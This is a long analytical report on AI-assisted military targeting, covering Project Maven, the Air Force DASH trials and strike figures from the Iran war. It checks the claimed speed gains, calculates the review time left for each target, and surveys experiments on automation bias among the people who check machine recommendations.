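The oldest way AI saves time in targeting is by searching images. A computer-vision model scans satellite images or live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle, a launcher or whatever else its developers trained it to find. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. But an analyst who looks mainly at the boxes will rarely notice anything the model didn't mark, and a box around a truck gives little information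 about the building next to it.

The platform also merges data that analysts used to collect by hand from separate systems, sometimes carrying printouts from terminals in different places. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and has added more since. Putting everything on one map probably accounts for most of Cukor's 97 per cent. It also removes an accidental check, because analysts who walked from one terminal to another had at least seen both records. On the merged map, users have to open a dot to find out whether the sources behind it are independent.

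The next step is to match targets to available forces. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, sees which aircraft or launchers are nearby and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. Fewer manual transfers should reduce both delay and copying errors.

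Language models are the newest addition to Maven. Palantir connects them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed describe several tools in it. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and run analyses on them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information. Maven Logic lets staff build functions that call a language model without writing code. Another feature helps with the slow paperwork of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

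Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. The models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, according to Manson, but they do not pick out the objects in the images. Anthropic's Claude has done this work in Maven so far. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not determine which, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

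A language model's written summary is harder for a supervisor to check than a yellow box on an image. Anyone can compare the box with the image in a second or two. To check a summary saying that activity at a site fits the pattern of a missile unit, someone has to go back to the detections behind it, which were summarized because there were too many to read.

### Twenty people against two thousand

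The best-known speed figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practised finding, approving and firing at targets. The exercises start with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

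Emelia Probasco and her colleagues at Georgetown University based their report on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on watching one development exercise in June 2023. Many of the people they interviewed had helped build the system. The report covers how the Army and its suppliers developed Maven, and deliberately leaves out the details of how the corps uses it. It therefore doesn't define "performance" in the comparison, so the word could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else.

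The figure of 20 also leaves out everyone who worked elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and people must label huge numbers of images before any model can be trained on them. A news item on NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page puts the planned cost of one labelling programme at more than $700 million. Some of the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell may also have done jobs that are necessary in a war but not in an exercise. The reduction in staff is surely large, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as a hundredfold.

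Later accounts have expanded the claim. In May 2025, NGA director Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said the corps had used Maven to "match and even exceed" the Iraq cell (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). By 2026, Tech Brew was applying a figure of about 20 people to the war in Iran.

Whitworth also said in his speech that, in one exercise, a unit he did not name had cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. The delay before NGA's models produce a detection, he said, had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. He said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, and then that the best way to judge a year's progress is to measure "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the model returns its answer. He gave no figure for how often the answer was right.

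An unnamed NGA official in Manson's book made an even larger claim, that computer vision had increased targeting speed tenfold and language models a further fivefold. GZERO Media (2026), also drawing on Manson, reports what looks like the same claim in absolute terms, that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. "Process" could mean anything from putting a dot on a map to finishing a target folder. The official was well placed to know, but gave no method that others could check.

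The gains are smaller when measured closer to the human decision. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a targeting officer in the 18th Airborne Corps could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. This is one person's estimate, and it is less than a threefold increase, from two minutes per target to 45 seconds. Manson's book has an officer describe the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, the targeter had begun as a sceptic and could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. NGA's analysts, who examine images more closely, sorted through 40 per cent more of them in a year with computer vision, as Whitworth said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*.

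The gain shrinks where people have to look at things, probably because software speeds up its own steps far more than it speeds up reading. But the jump from 30 to 80 still needs an explanation. The officer may have had better information on one screen and reached an equally good judgment in less time, or may have checked less. We can't tell which from the number of signatures.

Palantir's own figures are the hardest to use. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg in March 2026 that planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. He concluded that the software makes American personnel "50 times more productive than the adversary".

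These numbers are inconsistent. Six months is 26 weeks, so the older effort took 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks for 1,000 targets, while the newer one took two person-weeks for 2,000. That would be a 1,300- to 2,600-fold gain in targets per person-week, and it compares two American efforts, not an American effort with an adversary's. Sankar also starts from a different baseline than Probasco. He counts 50 to 100 planners and she counts more than 2,000 staff for the same war, presumably because he means the targets planned before the invasion and she means those that turned up during it. The multiple can vary widely with the baseline a speaker chooses.

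### The Air Force's timed trials

The US Air Force has come closer to a proper comparison. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with the work of military staff. It claimed that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. More detail is available on the other two, mostly from the Air Force's own public affairs office (Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

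| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets that others had already identified | Plan a course of action for varied problems, such as an air strike or the defence of a disabled ship |
| People without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent of plans judged workable |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97 per cent judged workable for the best tool |

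The DASH-2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, and amount to a 400-fold difference in the rate of producing plans. But he also told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports, for example, that some tools proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. An expert might notice that, but a tired officer could easily miss it. General Claude blamed the two weeks developers had to write the software, and he expected later versions to do better.

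According to Henley's account of the same trial, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true if the human plans were also poor. Evaluators accepted fewer than half of the human plans in DASH-3, and if the July results were similar, the software could match the staff and still often be wrong. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. The Air Force said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent, but nobody had yet run the corrected software.

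These percentages matter more at high volume. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of 6,000 are valid, 1,800 are not, and even at 97 per cent, 180 would be invalid. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the tools ranked their own recommendations. No staff will read 300 options for each decision, so in practice the ranking determines which few a commander considers, and a supervisor who chooses carefully among the top three has no control over which options the software ranked lower.

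DASH-3 is the better result for the machines, but Ohlund acknowledged its limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' usual training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. People and software received the same briefing of roughly 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents so that its software could process them.

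The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. Henley doesn't give an average for the tools or a result for the best human team, and doesn't explain what made a plan "viable". None of the tools was ready for operational use. They covered one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan.

These grounds don't justify dismissing the trial. Staff in a real war are also overloaded, under pressure and inexperienced in some part of their work, and software should prevent errors such as forgetting the range of a jammer. The tools have also had another year to improve. In September, Henley (2026) reported on a further DASH trial, which the Air Force says showed that people working with AI can significantly speed up the kill chain.

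The Air Force wants people to make the final decision on plans that the software proposes, but DASH-3 leaves open whether people who get about half of their own plans wrong under pressure can find the three faulty plans in every hundred from the software. Checking a plan may well be easier than making one, but the published results don't include how many of the software's errors the participants caught. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said that working with the tools had increased her trust in them.

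### How often the software recognises what it sees

DASH-2 started from targets that somebody had already identified. Identification is a different problem, and the public figures on it are few and old.

A week after Maven's first combat trials began in December 2017, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Yet Kraus, summarising Manson, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two figures may describe different versions or places, but both could also be true of one program. For example, if footage shows 100 vehicles and the program marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 marks, or 56 per cent, are wrong.

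An unexplained "accuracy" figure could mean either number. The difference matters because a reviewer can see and reject a false mark, but a missed object doesn't appear on the screen, and near a target it might be a civilian.

A program's usefulness also depends on which categories it can recognise. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft at one stage found the finer categories too difficult and reduced them to two, people and vehicles. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. An algorithm that reports only "person" may be highly accurate and still not help anyone decide whom a soldier may lawfully attack.

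The algorithms' performance also depends on the conditions in which they are used. When the war in Ukraine began, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or to tanks, and engineers retrained them overnight on new satellite images. Probasco found that soldiers in exercises noticed that an algorithm had become worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to fix it. This is encouraging because it shows users learning how their system fails. They were able to do this because they could see for themselves what the algorithm should have found.

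People still quote accuracy figures for Maven from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed closer to 60 per cent, and 30 per cent in snow (the numbers also appear in a syndicated story on Nordot). Tech Brew repeated the 60 per cent figure, dated to 2024, in its coverage of the Iran war. The figures are reasonable for 2024 but a poor guide to Maven's accuracy now, because computer vision has improved a great deal and Maven's developers have had two more years of data.

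NGA now says that its work on Maven has improved the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no numbers or test conditions. In May 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency had accredited its first two models under a new scheme for checking their reliability. One of them was in use in NGA Maven. Recognition on board drones has been harder. Manson told Bateman that algorithms retrained to spot Chinese warships sometimes recognised a destroyer, but that the effort fell short, partly because it was so hard to fit the software to many kinds of drone.

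If the current models do match human screeners, a reviewer gains less from looking at the same picture again than from checking what it can't show, such as who is inside a building and what they use it for.

### What exercises and demonstrations leave out

Exercise organisers could plant errors and measure what share of them the staff catch at different speeds, but nearly all the results that the Pentagon and its suppliers publish are about time and numbers.

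Practice targets are also easier to identify than real ones, because real opponents build decoys, hide launchers under bridges and learn what the other side's software detects. Henley's articles on DASH-2 and DASH-3 report no results for deception. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include the effects of weather, so human organisers announced closed airfields and delays.

Trials on firing ranges also have no civilians living near the targets. Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes as factors the DASH-3 tools took into account. A plan could score well on all of these and still hit a building full of families. Establishing who is near a target and whether the expected harm is excessive are among the slowest parts of the targeting cycle, so a trial that omits them will overstate how much faster the whole process has become.

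Demonstrations are weaker evidence still, because the supplier chooses the scenario. Palantir's 2023 film of an analyst chatting with an AI assistant about an enemy unit showed features that the company planned to build. Probasco, Matthew Burtell and two colleagues noted in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that developers had begun to advertise language-model systems that would analyse battlefield data and act on it. CSIS, which has no product to sell, says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is that the interface lets people validate the AI's labels, but this does not show how well they do so.

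Records of errors in actual operations might fill the gap if anyone kept them reliably. Maven can store post-strike damage assessments, but these mainly establish whether the weapon hit the intended place and what it destroyed. If the target file misidentified the place, the assessment may well record a success, and the mistake will not count against the software or the person who approved the target until someone investigates.

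## How much review time is left for each target: a calculation

Critics of AI targeting often argue that officers have less and less time to review what the software proposes, which raises the risk of error. Klare (2026) summarises this view among analysts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. One of them, Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, fears that approval could become a "mere formality". Supporters reply that the software does the tedious work and leaves people more time to think. Either could be right, depending on how many staff there are, how many targets they have to review and how they spend their time.

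### Minutes per target

Review time is the human attention that one target receives before approval. On average it is:

review time per target = (staff minutes − minutes spent gathering data) ÷ number of targets

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran (Department of War, *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'*, 2026). Suppose a cell of 20 people, the size the Army used in its Maven exercises, had to review 1,000 targets in one day. With ten people on shift at any time, the cell has 14,400 person-minutes, or 14.4 per target if software gathers all the information. A cell of 2,000, like the one in the 2003 Iraq war, would have 1,000 people on shift and 24 person-hours per target, before subtracting any time spent gathering information.

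Neither case describes what happened in Iran. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that thousands of people gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build the American target lists. However, 14.4 minutes overstates the review time for a cell of that size, because it assumes that nobody eats, attends a briefing or hands over to the next shift. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each have to look at the target, they get less than five minutes each.

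Adding analysts doesn't give the person who approves targets more time for each one. If whoever holds a single post must approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, that leaves 86 seconds per target, regardless of staff size. At 45 seconds each, the 18th Airborne Corps officer's pace with Maven, approving all 1,000 would take 12.5 hours. At the officer's old pace, it would take more than 33 hours. A command can avoid this limit by letting several officers approve targets, or by approving the list as a whole and leaving the individual checks to subordinates.

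Army leaders have hoped for much more. Probasco reports that they want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 members of the cell did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### From minutes to mistakes

Lost minutes do harm only if reviewers catch fewer mistakes as a result. The number of mistakes that get through is:

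expected mistaken strikes = targets × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The error rate here is the share of proposed targets that are wrong before anyone reviews them. If it is 2 per cent, 1,000 proposals contain 20 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the mistakes let two through, and those who catch 50 per cent let ten through.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives both formulas in a more general form, for patent offices, courts and journals that may receive more AI-written material than they can check. Naito calls the time constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the same caution applies here. The 2 per cent is an illustration, not a finding about Maven.

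There is some evidence that less review time lowers the catch rate. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual American patent examiners through promotions that cut the hours they had for each application. Each promotion cut the time by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*. After these modest cuts, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promotions also change other things about a job, and examining patents differs from reviewing targets, but both involve trained people judging files against a record.

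A redacted American military record that The Intercept published provides evidence from military targeting, but only from one case. After a strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child, the reviewer named time as the biggest factor in the corrected assessment. The analysts had felt pressure to deliver quickly the first time, but could now go over the recording methodically. Neither source gives the share of errors a reviewer would catch in 45 seconds. Measuring that would take experiments on reviewers.

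More targets mean more mistaken strikes, even if reviewers stay just as careful. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors, 100 targets a day produce one mistaken strike every five days, and 1,000 a day produce two every day. To return to one every five days, the command would have to raise the catch rate to 99 per cent or cut the error rate to 0.2 per cent.

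This effect depends on the total number of targets, not on the pace. If the reviews are equally good, a command can expect two mistakes whether it strikes the same 1,000 targets in one day or in ten. The objection to volume therefore applies only if faster targeting leads to more strikes overall, for instance because a slower staff would never have reached the bottom of its list.

In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), the deputy defence secretary during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, told Congress that the embassy was the only one of 900 targets that staffs had misidentified while developing it, or about 0.1 per cent. This rate covers only mistakes left after review, so it should be compared with the 0.2 per cent in the example, not the 2 per cent. Hamre's rate may be too low, because he also counted three other incidents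 in which human error had identified the wrong target, and 14 whose cause he could not yet give. If all of these were misidentifications, the total would be 18, or 2 per cent of the targets.

### When the reviewer reads the same record

The 1999 campaign attacked about 12 targets a day, so the people who reviewed the embassy target were under little time pressure by the standards of 2026. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) explains why they still missed the mistake. An intelligence officer had a street address for the Yugoslav arms agency and estimated its coordinates with a land navigation technique too imprecise for bombing. The officer chose a building about 300 metres from the right one. Officials discussed the proposal at three CIA meetings, but none of them asked how the location had been found.

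Reviewers at the American military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in the database. The CIA called this a "circular process". A search for protected sites nearby used the embassy's old address and found none.

In a shared-source failure, the reviewer checks a proposal against the record it came from, or against another record with the same mistake. The catch rate for such mistakes is close to zero, however long the reviewer looks. Software doesn't help if the program and the officer both take a site's identity from the target database, because neither will see a correction recorded elsewhere. Before the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an analyst had recorded changes at the site, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The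 US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The effect on the totals is large. Suppose the same 1,000 proposals contain 20 mistakes, five of them in a record that everyone uses.

| Review | Mistaken strikes if reviewers can detect all 20 mistakes | Mistaken strikes if five are in the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 50 per cent catch rate | 10 | 12.5 |
| One reviewer, 90 per cent catch rate | 2 | 6.5 |
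| Two independent reviewers, 90 per cent each | 0.2 | 5.15 |

The catch rates in the last column apply to the other 15 mistakes. Adding a second reviewer removes nine-tenths of the mistakes the first missed when both can detect every mistake, but only about a fifth when five mistakes are in the record they share. Giving each reviewer more time wouldn't help them catch those five unless they spent it looking at something outside the record.

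Before the Belgrade strike, an intelligence officer who had no responsibility for the target heard of it by chance and remembered having seen, years earlier, that the agency's headquarters was a block away. Three days before the strike, the officer telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening found information that supported the doubt. But the officer left for a training course without managing to pass it on, and by the next call to Naples the aircraft was in the air. A few more days might well have prevented the attack, because the officer had independent information and needed time to get it to somebody who could use it.

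Hamre identified a simpler remedy, which was to describe in the target folder how the analyst arrived at the location. Senior officers did not normally question a target's location at the approval stage, but he believed they would have if the folder had included this description. A platform could similarly show which source each identification came from, when, and which other sources merely repeat it.

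### What happens to the time saved

Comparing 14.4 minutes with 24 hours exaggerates the loss, because the larger cell spent most of its hours collecting data. Drew Cukor estimated that only 3 per cent of the time went on analysis, which would be 43 minutes of the 24 person-hours per target. If he is right, and if software now does all the gathering, the smaller cell has a third of the old analysis time per target, rather than the hundredth that the first comparison suggests.

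With a smaller cut in staff, each target can get more analysis time than before. Suppose that an analyst used to spend an hour on each target, 58.2 minutes gathering information and 1.8 minutes analyzing it. Once the gathering is automatic, the analyst can handle 33 targets an hour before the analysis time for each falls below its old level. At ten targets an hour, ten times the old rate, each gets six minutes of analysis, more than three times what it had before.

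This argument is strong, and it holds even if Cukor's estimate is somewhat off. If gathering took only 80 per cent of the time, the analyst could still handle five times as many targets without losing any review time per target. The argument depends more on the automation being nearly complete. If people still have to do a tenth of the gathering, because some feeds don't connect or some reports need a phone call, the break-even point falls from 33 targets an hour to about eight. Cukor's estimate was also an impression he gave in an interview about a programme he had built, and he had not timed anyone.

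Software might also reduce the error rate. In an early exercise, AI cut the time for a targeting decision from as long as five hours to one while accuracy improved, according to Army colonel Joe O'Callaghan in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. If the error rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.5, a command could strike four times as many targets with no more mistakes, as long as reviewers caught the same share of errors. But they might catch a smaller share, because people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate number of them, as Naito notes, drawing on earlier research. If the catch rate also dropped from 90 per cent to 50, 1,000 targets would produce 2.5 mistaken strikes instead of two, even though the software made a quarter as many errors.

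The time left for review therefore depends on what a command does with the hours AI saves. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), who favour wider use of such software, give an example from air-strike planning. Staffs now need 72 hours to prepare a day's sorties, and spend 12 to 18 of them assigning aircraft to missions. With AI the assignment might take a few hours. The command could give the saved time to the people who check targets, or it could shorten the 72 hours, which *Beyond Targeting* presents as an opportunity. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the software to free staff for work that needs human judgement. But the risks they list include leaders cutting people and time further once they see how fast the system works, and staff no longer comparing sources because they assume the software "already cross-checks everything".

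During the Iran war, leaders at the top pushed for speed. Hegseth told reporters on 31 March that the troops he had just visited wanted "everything faster" and "more targets", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). This is a politician's account of morale and doesn't establish how any staff divided its time.

Naito's argument that review must eventually fail depends on the assumption that anyone may submit material, so reviewers cannot control how much arrives. Unlike a patent office, a command decides how many proposals to generate and how many to approve. It can set a minimum review time and rearrange the first formula to calculate how many targets its staff can review. With 14,400 staff minutes a day and a minimum of 30 minutes per target, they can review 480 targets a day.

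### Why a strike rate is not a review rate

The one-day figures above, like those of critics who divide the first day's strikes by the first day's minutes, assume that staff reviewed each target on the day it was struck. For most of the opening attack on Iran, this is almost certainly false. Caine said the attack was the product of months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets. According to Albergotti, the United States had compiled its target list over decades, and military lawyers had scrutinised it. If ten people on shift had spread the review of 1,000 targets over 30 days, each target would have had more than seven person-hours of review.

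But only checks made after a target changes can reveal that its folder is out of date, and the last opportunity is just before the strike. Albergotti's sources describe a human check in the final 24 to 48 hours. If ten people on shift had to repeat that check for 1,000 targets, they would have between 14 and 29 minutes for each. That might be enough to compare a new satellite image with an old one. Without such a comparison, the sources said, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

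The time between review and strike is shortest for dynamic targets. Lopez (2026), in *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*, reports from a Pentagon briefing that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, 4,000 of them dynamic. That is about 105 dynamic targets a day, which would leave ten people on shift more than two person-hours for each. Hegseth counted 200 dynamic strikes on the night before his briefing. Over a 12-hour night, the same ten people would still have had 36 person-minutes per strike.

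These averages overstate the review time. Dynamic targets don't arrive at even intervals, and if a launcher will be in the open for ten minutes, ten people can't give it 100 minutes of review, because the lawyer has to wait for the analyst and the commander has to wait for both. But some of the sites may have had target folders for years, since Hegseth defined a dynamic strike as one in which the pilot receives a new target during the flight. Calculating the actual review time would require knowing how long each strike took to go from detection to approval, and what checks staff had done before the aircraft took off.

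## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

Experimenters can measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, because they write the incorrect recommendations themselves. Most of the evidence on catch rates therefore comes from laboratories and online surveys.

Experiments on people who check machine recommendations mainly concern automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They warn that it erodes the user's ability to control the system. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving an attack on a clinic that the software has labelled a barracks. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a clinic beside a real barracks. Experiments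 on targeting have mostly measured commission errors.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were directing armed drones and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey images of places for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether the symbol had meant enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing to fire a missile or withdraw.

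The robot had told participants that it could process images but could make mistakes. Its advice was actually random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time, regardless of the correct answer.

In the first experiment, 135 people at a university faced either a life-sized robot or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed with their identification, they reversed it 58.3 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online and did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Nearly everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed. Accuracy in the first experiment was 72.1 per cent before the advice and 53.8 per cent after the robot had disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. If initial answers in the first experiment were about as accurate in rounds with disagreement as in the others, people gave up roughly half of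 their correct answers when the robot disagreed.

Participants who were unsure of their answer and believed that the robot was competent had good reason to switch. Those who changed their answer had been only 49 per cent confident in it on average, against 66 per cent for those who did not, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. But they had no evidence that it was competent, since nobody told them after a round who had been right. An officer who has never learned how often the targeting software fails, or on what, is in much the same position.

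Participants were also less willing to reverse a judgment of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so they were aware of the stakes. Their caution only partly limited the damage.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features hidden. Each cadet answered, usually received advice, and could then change the answer. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

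The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from a sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same task for Horowitz and Kahn in 2022.

In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the public sample switched to a wrong answer on its advice 9 per cent of the time, and the cadets 3.9 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. In that half, the rates were 18.2 per cent for the public sample and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or a machine. The public sample switched about as often whichever way the adviser's testing was described.

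The 8 per cent rate counts only cases in which cadets switched their answer to follow wrong advice. It leaves out cases in which they had already made the same mistake, so they did not necessarily catch the other 92 per cent of wrong recommendations. The practice scores give a rough idea of how often cadets made the mistake on their own.

| | Cadets | Public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice, in practice | 77% | 52% |
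| Abandoned a right answer for wrong advice | 8% | 18% |
| Wrong recommendations caught (the difference) | about 69% | about 34% |

The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true catch rates were probably somewhat lower. Still, most of the 35-point gap between the groups comes from the first row, and resistance to the machine accounts for only ten points. The public sample did little better in the practice rounds than if they had guessed between the two possible answers, and people who can't do a task unaided can't check a machine that does it.

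The study doesn't establish that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets volunteered (45 per cent of those invited took part, for a small course bonus), nearly three-quarters of them were men, and they took the test three years after the public sample, by which time chatbots had made AI familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aeroplane by its wings doesn't depend on these factors. That is fair for the first answer, but less so for the decision to believe an algorithm.

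### When the adviser makes an argument

Unlike these two tasks, judging whether civilian harm would be excessive has no right answer that an experimenter could set in advance. An adviser could also influence that judgment a good deal.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a simulated command post. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, the cadets had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would leave about six million people dead in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would leave about four million dead.

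After making a first choice, each cadet read the assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths by sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer. The assistant then recommended protecting the civilians at the cost of more soldiers' lives, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their first answer. After the first recommendation, 49 per cent of cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 48 per cent of those with a human assistant.

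No group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Cadets may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to respond to the advice. But the result still casts some doubt on the idea that the machine supplies facts and the human supplies values, because the recommendation contained no new facts. It drew attention to one consideration and then to another, and nearly half the cadets changed their answers after the first. Tossell and colleagues suggest that such systems should present competing considerations together, not one at a time.

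A language model that summarises the case for a strike can do the same thing without anyone intending it, by what it puts first and what it leaves out. Research on whether explanations help people spot bad advice, reviewed in Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), is not very encouraging. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the review, the designs that work best push users to verify the output independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too taxing can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

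Fluency by itself may matter less than feared. In the second drone experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared robots that talked and responded to the participant with one that only displayed "enemy" or "civilian" in a text box during the rounds. Participants gave way to the talking robots in 68 to 69 per cent of disagreements and to the text-only robot in 65 per cent. But the talking robots did little more than say that they disagreed. None of these experiments tested whether a reviewer would catch an error in a well-written page of reasons for attacking a particular building, as the use of language models in targeting requires.

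### Working against the clock

People under time pressure turn to the machine more. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, asked 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to match cruise missiles with missions in five minutes. They could do it by hand or use an algorithm, which gave a workable plan but usually not the best one. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again. The odds that they would use the algorithm roughly doubled, although with so few people the true increase could be anything from 16 per cent to more than threefold.

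Their plans did not get measurably worse under time pressure. Perhaps the pressure was too mild to harm the plans, or perhaps the algorithm made up for its effects. Relying more on a machine when time is short is sensible if the machine is reliable, and this one never broke a hard rule, such as which type of warhead a mission needed.

An earlier paper-based test for the Navy's Tomahawk missile examined what happens when the computer's recommendation is wrong. Sixty-four engineering students had to choose which missile in flight to redirect to a new target, once with the computer's ranking of the options and once without it. The ranking made them faster but made no significant difference to their accuracy overall. For half the students, however, the experimenters added a piece of intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong. These students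 gave significantly more wrong answers than those with a correct ranking. They had the contrary information in front of them and had passed a quiz on how to read the display, so ignorance of the task is unlikely to explain their errors.

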